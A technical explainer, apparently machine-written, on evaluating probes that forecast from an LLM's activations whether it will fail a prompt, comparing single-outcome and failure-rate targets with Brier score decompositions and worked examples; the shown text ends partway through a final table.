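# Scoring probes of a model's knowledge of its own failures: single outcomes or per-prompt failure rates

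## What the probe predicts and what it can be compared with

A failure probe is a small statistical model that estimates how likely a large language model is to get a prompt wrong. It makes the estimate from the language model's internal activity, often before the model has written any of its answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses such estimates to save money by choosing which of several models should handle a question. The estimates can also provide evidence about whether a model holds information about its own limits, which *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) investigates.

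An evaluator judges a probe by comparing its forecasts with what the language model then does. The model can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so the evaluator can compare the forecast either with the result of a single attempt or with the share of many attempts that failed.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, called its hidden state. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) studied a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state.

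A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict something from these activations while the language model stays frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version as a way to see what each layer of a neural network contains. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The common logistic form then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network trained on the activations might compute the answer itself, whereas a weighted sum can only pick up information that the language model already represents in an accessible form.

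Di Cicco gave the model 444 programming tasks and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had produced any code. The model then wrote one program per task, and unit tests marked it pass or fail. Di Cicco used logistic regression to train a probe to predict the marks from the hidden states on four fifths of the tasks, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Testing on held-out tasks matters because, with 2,560 numbers per task and only 444 tasks, a probe can fit its training marks very well and still do no better than chance on new tasks.

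Some probes give a score that isn't a probability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged the activations for questions the model got right, did the same for questions it got wrong, and scored each question by its position along the line through the two averages. Such a score can rank questions, but researchers have to convert it to a probability before they can check whether the model fails three times in ten when the probe predicts a 0.3 chance of failure.

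Where the probe takes its input also affects whether its forecast can vary between attempts at the same prompt. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the hidden state after the model's written reasoning and just before its answer. By then the attempts have diverged, so they can get different forecasts. A probe at the end of the prompt has the same input every time, apart from rounding, and gives one forecast for all attempts.

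### Why the same prompt can pass and then fail

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely one.

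A rollout is one sampled attempt at a prompt, with its pass or fail grade. The decoding policy is the set of rules for drawing an answer: the temperature, the reasoning budget, and whether the final answer comes from a single sample or a vote among several. Changing the policy can change how often the same model fails on the same prompt.

Small differences early in a rollout grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at real software problems. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so more than a third of the problems had mixed results. A stronger agent also had mixed results in *ORAgentBench*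 (2026), a test of planning and optimisation tasks. Over three identical runs, it solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once and 14 all three times.

A prompt's outcome can vary between runs even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, which can change which token the model chooses when two are nearly tied. When the company made the order independent of the load, all 1,000 texts were identical.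 On a system like that, a prompt either always passes or always fails, but most evaluators do not have one.

### The failure rate, its estimate and the forecast

The failure rate, q, is the probability that a rollout on a given prompt fails under a fixed decoding policy. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly treat the probability of success for a fixed task, agent and grader as a fixed, generally unknown number, with only the outcome varying between attempts. So q can differ on the same prompt between two models, or for one model under a stricter grader.

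An evaluator cannot observe q directly, but can estimate it by running K rollouts and dividing the number of failures by K. This failure frequency is written q-hat. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates the same way, with 50 rollouts per prompt for their smaller models and only 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, which needs more compute per rollout.

If a model fails three of ten rollouts on a prompt, its failure frequency is 0.3. An evaluator who runs the prompt only once records 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass. Neither number describes the model's performance on this prompt well, but the frequency is much better. It can still differ from the true failure rate q, because a prompt with a true rate of 0.2 or 0.4 also gives exactly three failures in ten about one time in five.

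The probe's forecast, p, is a probability of failure. A probe at the end of the prompt gives the same p for all ten rollouts, so it cannot forecast 1 for the three that fail and 0 for the seven that pass. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out in a footnote that at a temperature above 0 the grade is partly random, so no classifier can predict it perfectly. The best forecast such a probe can give is p = q.

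### The Brier score

Weather forecasters had this problem long before there were language models. A forecaster says "30% chance of rain", and it either rains or it doesn't. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a score that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to announce something other than what they believed. The modern form of his score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

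Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means every forecast was completely certain and wrong. Brier's original version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.

Suppose the invented prompt's true failure rate is exactly 0.3, and score three possible forecasts over ten rollouts with three failures.

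- A forecast of 0.3 costs 0.49 on each failure and 0.09 on each pass, which averages 0.21.
- A forecast of 0 costs 1 on each failure and nothing on a pass, which averages 0.30.
- A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 every time.

The honest forecast wins, and a line of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through, explains why it always does. The expected score for one prompt is

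q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A score with this property is called strictly proper, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. On the same ten rollouts, it averages 0.42 for the correct forecast of 0.3 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 0. A probe tuned to minimize it would learn to forecast 0 for any prompt on which the model passes more often than it fails.

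In Brier's example, which uses the same rate, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who always said 0.3 would have scored 0.42, and one who always said 0.2 would have scored 0.44 (0.21 and 0.22 on the modern scale). The actual forecasts in his table scored better, at 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), because they gave higher chances of rain to the wet occasions than to the dry ones. Brier thought that forecasters who use only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were "fooling nobody but" themselves. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, later split the score into terms for uncertainty, reliability and resolution.

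### Calibration and ranking

Studies of probes often report other measures beside the Brier score or in place of it.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher failure forecast than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast doesn't change it.

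Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed failure frequency in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The result depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a different calibration measure as its main one, though it also computes ECE over ten equal bins.

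Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two orderings agree, ranging from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It suits failure frequencies, which can take many values. Lugoloobi and colleagues used it for rates and used AUROC for single pass-or-fail results. A rank correlation of 0.6 is not comparable with an AUROC of 0.6.

Calibration is how closely a probe's forecasts match the observed failure rates of the prompts given those forecasts. Resolution is how much the observed failure rate varies between groups of prompts with different forecasts. A probe can have either without the other. In a set of 100 prompts with one rollout each, 50 might have a failure rate of 0.1 and produce 5 failures, while the other 50 have a rate of 0.5 and produce 25. The average rate is then 0.3.

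| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the average | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| States the true rates | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Exaggerates | 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who always states the average is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one prompt from another. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, calls a forecaster with no resolution "uninformed". *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that ECE does not detect this fault. A forecaster who exaggerates can tell prompts apart but is poorly calibrated, which AUROC does not detect. Xi and colleagues cite a comparison of 80 language models in which a model's rank on calibration barely predicted its rank on telling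 right answers from wrong ones.

### Forecasts of failure and forecasts of success

From here on, p is the forecast probability of failure. Many studies report the probability of success instead. Replacing p with 1 − p and swapping the 0s and 1s in the outcomes converts one to the other. This changes the sign of every difference p − y but not its size, so the Brier score and its parts stay the same. AUROC also stays the same, because the conversion doesn't change which pairs of a failure and a success are ranked correctly. Problems arise only if someone converts the forecasts but not the outcomes.

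### The choice of target

For each prompt, the evaluator can compare the probe's forecast p with a single outcome or with a failure frequency. On the invented prompt, which has a true failure rate of 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against a single outcome but a squared error of 0 against the true rate. AUROC raises a similar difficulty, because the forecaster in the table who states every rate exactly still reaches only 0.74 against single outcomes. An evaluator therefore has to choose which target to score the probe against and work out which results that choice changes.

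## Choosing the target

Single outcomes and failure rates are only two of the targets in use. An evaluator can also set a threshold on the failure rate and ask whether the model fails on a prompt more than, say, half the time. Other options are to grade the model's answer at temperature 0 (the greedy answer), grade a majority vote among several sampled answers, or count a prompt as failed only if all K attempts fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues used several of these and called them "distinct prediction targets".

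### How far apart the targets are

The table gives the values of four targets for prompts with different failure rates, assuming independent rollouts.

| Failure rate q | One sample fails | Rate above one half? | Majority of 5 fails | All 5 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | No | at most 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 30% | No | at most 16.3% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 50% | No | at most 50% | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | Yes | at most 83.7% | 16.8% |
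| 0.9 | 90% | Yes | at most 99.1% | 59.0% |

A probe that forecasts 0.3 for the invented prompt gives the exact probability that a single sample fails. But 0.3 is almost twice the highest possible failure rate of a vote among five samples, and more than 100 times the chance that all five fail. An evaluator who scored this probe against votes would call it badly calibrated, despite its exact forecast for single samples.

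Using a threshold to turn the failure rate into a yes-or-no target changes what a forecast means. If the target is whether a prompt fails more than half the time, a forecaster who knew the invented prompt's rate would give 0, because it does not fail that often. A forecast of 0.3 would mean a 30% chance that the prompt fails more than half the time. It would express the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate, and the rate itself could be anything.

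Half of the 100 invented prompts have a failure rate of 0.1, and half have a rate of 0.5. A threshold of one half puts them all in the same class, so AUROC can't be computed. A threshold of 0.25 separates the two groups. The forecaster who states the true rates then has an AUROC of 1, up from 0.74 against single outcomes, and a Brier score of 0.13. The forecaster who exaggerates the rates to 0 and 1 has a perfect Brier score of 0, compared with 0.30 against single outcomes. A threshold can still be a sensible target for an engineer who wants a list of unreliable prompts, but it rewards a probe for pushing its forecasts to the extremes.

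The failure rate does not determine whether the greedy answer fails, because the most likely first step need not lead to the most common result. Suppose a model can open its answer in four ways, with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and only the first leads to a wrong answer. Its greedy answer always fails, even though only 30% of its samples do. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues graded one greedy answer per question (temperature 0), so their results may not carry over to sampled answers.

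Votes also depend on more than the failure rate. A vote among five samples can fail only if at least three of them are wrong, which happens 16.3% of the time when q is 0.3. The vote fails that often only if all the wrong answers agree. If no two wrong answers are the same, two correct ones are enough to win, and the vote fails or ties 3.1% of the time. Two prompts with the same failure rate can therefore have different results under voting, and no formula converts a forecast for one target into a forecast for the other. For one small mathematics model, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 on greedy answers and 0.76 on votes among five.

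Failure of all K attempts is a suitable target for a programmer who can run tests and keep any attempt that passes. For a single prompt, its probability is q to the power K, but this formula does not work for an average over prompts with different failure rates. The model fails on the 100 invented prompts 30% of the time on average, and 0.3 to the fifth power is 0.24%. The chance that it fails five times in a row on a randomly chosen prompt is 1.6%, because nearly all such runs come from the harder half. So even if a probe correctly forecasts 0.3 for a mixed group, an evaluator cannot raise that forecast to the fifth power to get the chance of five failures in a row.

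### Before and after the answer

The right target also depends on whether the probe runs before or after the model answers. A probe that reads only the prompt can do no better than forecast the prompt's failure rate, q, because the model has not yet sampled an answer. A probe that runs after the model has answered can in principle tell a good answer from a bad one, so a perfect probe would forecast 1 for every failure and 0 for every pass.

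This perfect late probe has a Brier score of 0 against the outcome of each answer, but a mean squared error of 0.21 against the prompt's failure rate of 0.3. A perfect early probe has a Brier score of 0.21 against the outcomes and a mean squared error of 0 against the failure rate. The prompt's failure rate is too coarse a target for a probe that reads a finished answer, because the rate is the same for good and bad answers to the same question.

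A probe can also read the model's activations partway through a rollout. Suppose that, after a few dozen tokens, half the rollouts on the invented prompt have taken an approach that fails 10% of the time and half have taken one that fails 50% of the time. The best forecasts for the two groups are then 0.1 and 0.5. Their expected Brier score against single outcomes is 0.17, better than the 0.21 for a constant forecast of 0.3. An evaluator who compared them with the prompt's overall failure rate of 0.3 would record an error of 0.2 every time and conclude that the probe had got worse.

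Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a signal of this kind in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers several times for each token. A probe read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on synthetic logic problems, using only rollouts that had not yet stated an answer. Given a correct and an incorrect rollout on the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. A probe at the end of the prompt could not separate the two at all. The result is based on 73 pairs, and the same test on grade-school mathematics was inconclusive.

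Kirin's earlier experiments show how easily an evaluator can misjudge where the probe should stop reading. The probe read everything up to the line headed "final answer", but in 56% of the gradable rollouts in one set, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one.

Later readings do better for reasons besides sampling luck. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models before and after they answered questions on facts, logic and mathematics. The probes that read after the answer were better calibrated through most of each network. Kale ran the models at temperature 0, which removes random draws, so the gain probably comes from computation during answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also found a weak confidence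 signal at the token just before the answer and a richer one after it.

Still, a late probe may use little of the information available to it. Xi and colleagues trained their probe, which reads just before the answer, on the outcome of each rollout. Among rollouts on the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for the other, well below its AUROC across all questions. When they used the probe to pick the best of several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote. The probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer, although its training target allowed it to learn more. An evaluator can detect this only by scoring each rollout against its own outcome and comparing rollouts within a question.

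### The P(IK) study

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study from Anthropic, used one target for training and another for scoring. It examined two kinds of self-assessment in models of up to 52 billion parameters. For P(True), the researchers showed a model a proposed answer and asked whether it was true. For P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. One minus P(IK) is therefore a forecast of failure made before the model answers.

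*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used 30 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1, to build its training data. If 20 were correct and 10 were wrong, the data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The total training loss is the same as for 30 copies that all carry the label two thirds, so the model was in effect learning a success rate. The whole model was trained together with an added output for P(IK). Unlike a probe on a frozen model, this method shows what a model can learn to predict about itself rather than what its activations contained beforehand.

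Kadavath and colleagues defined the "ground truth" P(IK) as the fraction of a model's 30 answers to a question that were correct. But to compute AUROC and Brier scores, they turned that fraction into a binary label with a threshold of 0.5, so a question with 16 correct answers got the same label as one with 30. A model that had learned its training target perfectly would forecast 0.6 for a question with 18 correct answers. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16 against the binary label, while a forecast of 1 would get a perfect score of 0.

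They mainly tested whether P(IK) would carry over to new tasks. The table compares the 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia alone with the same model trained on the first four tasks listed.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
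| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The worst result was on LAMBADA, where the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting one half. The model trained on trivia gave low P(IK) to nearly every passage, including those it could complete. Arithmetic had a milder version of the same fault. The ranking there was already very good, and most of the later improvement was in the Brier score.

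On GSM8K the model rarely got more than half of its 30 answers right, and Kadavath and colleagues lowered the success rate needed to count a problem as known to 0.25 in some of their plots, but kept it at 0.5 in the table. A problem with 10 correct answers out of 30 therefore counts as known in those plots and as unknown in the table. They also warn that the GSM8K Brier scores are somewhat misleading, because the model got most of the problems wrong and gave them a low P(IK).

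A high success rate need not mean knowledge, either. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" credits Owain Evans, in a footnote, with the example of asking a model for a composite number (one divisible by something other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. Since 74 of these numbers are composite, a model picking at random would succeed about three times in four. A P(IK) of 0.74 would be an accurate forecast, but the success would be luck. Cutting at 0.5 makes this worse, because it turns the 0.74 into "I know".

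P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different data, and trained each to estimate its own P(IK). On 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was only slightly more confident on the questions that it alone answered correctly. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846), but both predicted A's results equally well.

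The forecast also changed with the prompt. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, and 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer preceded the question. A failure rate depends on the whole prompt, so an evaluator who adds a document or changes the worked examples has to measure it again.

### The same dispute over human labels

Dataset builders face a similar choice when annotators disagree, and they usually keep the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argued that this makes the usual calibration measures meaningless.

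Baan and colleagues drew their evidence from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair combines a description of an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom with the claim that she is sewing. The votes were 35 for "follows", 34 for "contradicts" and 31 for neither. They imagined an oracle that forecasts these shares exactly. It would give "follows" a probability of 0.35, and "follows" would be scored as correct because it is the majority label.

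The oracle's most probable label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary classifier, RoBERTa, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although it matched the majority label on only 74% of items. Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number to make it more or less confident. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. They proposed comparing forecasts with the vote shares item by item.

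Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, produced the same effect in an artificial dataset where one cluster of items had labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels improved calibration to those labels, cutting the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11%, but worsened calibration to labels drawn at random from the true split, raising the ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%.

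*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and treats the distribution of votes as the ground truth wherever the disagreement is genuine. But genuine disagreement is hard to separate from noise, as Baan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a question has a definite answer and each of 100 annotators independently slips 30% of the time. The vote share for the right answer will be near 0.7, but the majority will almost certainly be right, so a confidence of 0.7 in the majority's answer would be far too low. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), Baan, Fernández and colleagues distinguish the chance that a model's prediction is wrong from the spread of human opinion, and advise against using one set of probabilities for both.

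This objection is much weaker for a model's rollouts. The evaluator grades every attempt against the same answer key, and a careless slip by the model is a real failure for whoever receives that answer. Voting would remove many of the slips, but only for users whose system takes a vote. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes a related distinction with a biased coin. Someone who has to call the toss should always name the more likely side, but someone who wants to know the odds needs the actual probability. A majority label is the right target for a probe on a system that votes, but not for one meant to give the probability that a single attempt will fail.

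### The case for single outcomes

Most users ask once and get one answer, so they never see a failure rate. A forecast is useful to them if failures occur as often as it predicts. Tao and colleagues still measure ECE with individually drawn labels because it reflects the overconfidence a user would experience.

One outcome per prompt is enough for a proper score, because forecasting the failure rate gives the best expected Brier score whether the evaluator draws one outcome or fifty. With many prompts, the random variation in individual outcomes largely averages out. More prompts do not help in the same way with a majority label or a thresholded rate, because those labels measure something other than the failure rate.

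Tao and colleagues tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 51 human labels each. Fitting the temperature to majority labels left an expected calibration error of 4.29% against the human label distribution. Fitting it to one randomly drawn human label per image left an error of 1.53%, nearly the same as the 1.51% from fitting it to the full distribution.

Training a large network on single labels is harder. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on the same dataset and drew a fresh human label for every image at the start of each pass through the data. They proved that this gives the same expected loss as training on the vote shares. The measured results were also similar. The error against the human distribution, measured by a logarithmic score where lower is better, was 0.505 with fresh labels, 0.510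 with vote shares and 0.728 with majority labels. But when they kept each drawn label for 50 passes before replacing it, the error rose from 0.503 to 0.669.

The two studies are consistent if the problem is memorisation. Tao and colleagues fitted a single number, which cannot memorise thousands of labels, whereas a whole network can. A linear probe with a few thousand weights lies between the two, so repeated rollouts may well help in training it. But a probe cannot have memorised the outcomes of prompts it has never seen, so single outcomes remain a fair target for scoring. They also need fewer rollouts per prompt, which lets an evaluator test more prompts.

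Single outcomes reveal little about any one prompt's failure rate. A single pass is compatible with a failure rate of 0.1 or 0.7, so the evaluator can't tell which forecasts are off. The best achievable score also depends on the prompts. A perfect probe that makes its forecast before the model answers has an expected Brier score of 0.09 if every prompt fails 10% of the time and 0.21 if every prompt fails 30% of the time. A score of 0.15 would therefore be poor on the easier set but better than any such probe could expect on the harder one.

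## Splitting the Brier score under both targets

A Brier score depends on the prompts as well as on the probe. Murphy's decomposition helps an evaluator tell these influences apart by splitting the score into three terms:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

The reliability term, REL, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The resolution term, RES, measures resolution, so higher is better. The uncertainty term, UNC, is the Brier score of always forecasting the average failure rate and does not depend on the probe.

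Suppose three probes make forecasts for 1,000 prompts. The model has a failure rate of 0.1 on 500 of them, 0.5 on 300 and 0.9 on 200. If failures occur exactly as often as these rates imply, one attempt at every prompt produces 50, 150 and 180 failures, or 380 in all.

- Probe A forecasts 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which are the true rates.
- Probe B forecasts 0.25 for the first two groups and 0.9 for the third.
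- Probe C forecasts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

### Deriving the three terms

Sort the prompts by forecast, so that every prompt in group k has the same forecast, P. Let n be the number of prompts in the group and f the share of them that failed. The average of (P − y)² over the group splits in the same way as the expected score for a single prompt, with f in place of q:

Average of (P − y)² = (P − f)² + f(1 − f)

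The first term on the right is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed failure rate. Averaging it over all N prompts gives the reliability term:

REL = Σ (n/N) × (P − f)²

The second term, f(1 − f), is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The law of total variance states that the variance over a whole set equals the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the group averages. If F is the failure rate over all prompts, the variance over the whole set is UNC and the variance of the group averages is RES:

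UNC = F(1 − F)

RES = Σ (n/N) × (f − F)²

The average variance within groups is therefore UNC − RES, and adding REL gives Murphy's formula. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) presents this derivation, which is much shorter than Murphy's own.

For probe C, REL is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.028. The overall failure rate is 0.38, so UNC is 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.2356. RES is 0.5 × 0.28² + 0.3 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.52² = 0.0976. The Brier score is 0.028 − 0.0976 + 0.2356 = 0.166.

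Siegert shows that REL and RES are also differences between Brier scores. A simple way to recalibrate the forecasts is to replace each one with the observed failure rate of its group. REL is the original forecasts' score minus the recalibrated forecasts' score, and RES is the score from always forecasting the average failure rate minus the recalibrated forecasts' score. Probe C's recalibrated forecasts score 0.138, so REL is 0.166 − 0.138 and RES is 0.2356 − 0.138.

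Written this way, the split depends on how the evaluator recalibrates. Siegert tested the split on yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the previous one. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139, which fell to 0.116 when they were recalibrated in five bins but only to 0.128 with a smooth logistic curve. Binning therefore gave a REL of 0.022 and a RES of 0.125, while the logistic curve gave 0.010 and 0.113. Most probes give nearly every prompt its own forecast, so their evaluators must also choose how to recalibrate, and binning introduces further errors.

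The evaluator also chooses the reference forecast. Siegert warns that the overall average is often a poor choice, because a forecaster can look skilful just by matching an obvious pattern in the data. Suppose the 200 hardest invented prompts come from one benchmark and the other 800 from another. Someone who had never seen the model's activations could forecast each benchmark's average failure rate, 0.9 or 0.25, exactly as probe B does. Against this stronger reference, probe B's resolution falls from 0.0676 to 0, and probe A's from 0.0976 to 0.03.

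REL and RES can also change separately over time. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells, before and after practising with an AI's predictions. One group saw cautious probabilities, another more extreme ones, and a third only yes-or-no answers. Calibration improved only in the cautious-probability group, where REL fell by 0.020 to 0.041. That group's resolution rose by 0.010, not clearly more than in the other groups. Its members had mainly learned to give less extreme judgments, which a Brier score alone would not have shown.

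### From single outcomes to failure frequencies

The algebra for a group of prompts with the same forecast also works for K rollouts of one prompt. If the forecast p is the same for every rollout and a share q-hat of them fail, then

(1/K) × Σ (p − y)² = (p − q-hat)² + q-hat(1 − q-hat)

The left side is the average Brier score against single outcomes. The first term on the right is the squared error against the failure frequency. The equation is exact for any number of rollouts, even if they are not independent. For a forecast of 0.25 and three failures in ten, the left side is 0.2125 and the right side is 0.0025 + 0.21.

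The extra term, q-hat(1 − q-hat), depends only on the rollouts, so it is the same for every probe. If one probe beats another by 0.01 against the single outcomes from a set of rollouts, it also beats it by 0.01 against the failure frequencies from those rollouts. Converting the outcomes to frequencies therefore never changes how the probes rank.

Both calculations must give each prompt the same weight. If one prompt has 50 rollouts and another has 5, pooling all the rollouts gives the first prompt ten times the weight of the second, whereas averaging over prompts weights them equally. This difference in weighting can reverse the ranking of two probes.

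The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, has a similar identity. *Accounting for Observational Uncertainty in Forecast Verification* finds that a logarithmic score against the truth differs from one against uncertain observations by the average uncertainty of the observations. Absolute error has no such identity. On the prompt where the model fails three times in ten, a forecast of 0 minimises the average absolute error against single outcomes, but a forecast of 0.3 minimises the error against the failure frequency.

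### Forecasts that vary between rollouts

A probe that reads part of the answer can give each rollout its own forecast, and the identity then breaks down. Let m be the average forecast over the rollouts of one prompt. The two average errors are

Against outcomes: (m − q-hat)² + Var(p) + q-hat(1 − q-hat) − 2Cov(p, y)

Against the failure frequency: (m − q-hat)² + Var(p)

The first line applies the covariance decomposition that Yates published in 1982, and that Hebling Vieira rearranges, within a single prompt. The covariance, Cov(p, y), is positive when the probe gives higher forecasts to the rollouts that fail. It depends on the probe and appears only in the error against outcomes, so the two targets can rank probes differently. If a probe reads only the prompt, the variance of its forecasts and the covariance are both zero, and the simple identity holds again.

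In the earlier example, a prompt's rollouts split between two approaches, and a probe that recognises the approach forecasts 0.1 or 0.5. Its forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and a covariance with the outcomes of 0.04. The outcomes have a variance of 0.21, so the probe's Brier score is 0.04 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.17. When the probe is scored against the prompt's failure frequency instead, the covariance drops out and the variance of its forecasts counts as an error of 0.04.

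Varying the forecast across a prompt's rollouts improves the score against outcomes when twice the covariance between forecast and outcome exceeds the forecast's variance. The same variation always worsens the score against the failure frequency, even when it is informative. An evaluator who wants a failure rate from a late probe can first average its forecasts over each prompt's rollouts. The simple identity then holds for the averages, but averaging removes anything the probe had detected about individual rollouts.

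### The three terms under both targets

To score a probe that reads only the prompt against true failure rates, sort the prompts by forecast as before. Within each group, the average squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the group's average rate, plus the variance of the true rates in the group. Averaging over the groups and applying the law of total variance again gives

Mean of (p − q)² = REL − RES + Var(q)

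REL and RES are the same under both targets because they depend only on each group's average, and the outcomes in a group have the same expected average as its failure rates. If the evaluator uses the same rollouts for both targets, the values match exactly. If the numbers of rollouts differ, noise in the estimated frequencies affects the two calculations by different amounts.

The only new term is Var(q), the variance of the failure rates, which replaces UNC. If q-bar is the average failure rate, UNC is q-bar(1 − q-bar), and

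q-bar(1 − q-bar) − Var(q) = E[q(1 − q)]

The right side is the average, over all prompts, of the variance from drawing one outcome at random. No forecast made before the answer can remove this variance. For the 1,000 invented prompts, it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.138, which leaves 0.0976 for Var(q).

Candille and Talagrand (2008) made a similar change of target for weather forecasts in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*. They treated each imperfect observation as a probability distribution and found that the split into reliability and resolution still worked. In their simulations, the change made reliability worse and could improve resolution. They built each distribution from one observation and an assumed error, whereas a failure frequency is the average of the outcomes it replaces.

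The table shows the three probes under both targets. Skill is the percentage by which a probe reduces the error of always forecasting the average of 0.38.

| Probe | REL | RES | Brier score, outcomes | Squared error, true rates | Skill, outcomes | Skill, true rates | AUROC, outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0976 | 0.138 | 0 | 41% | 100% | 0.848 |
| B | 0 | 0.0676 | 0.168 | 0.030 | 29% | 69% | 0.721 |
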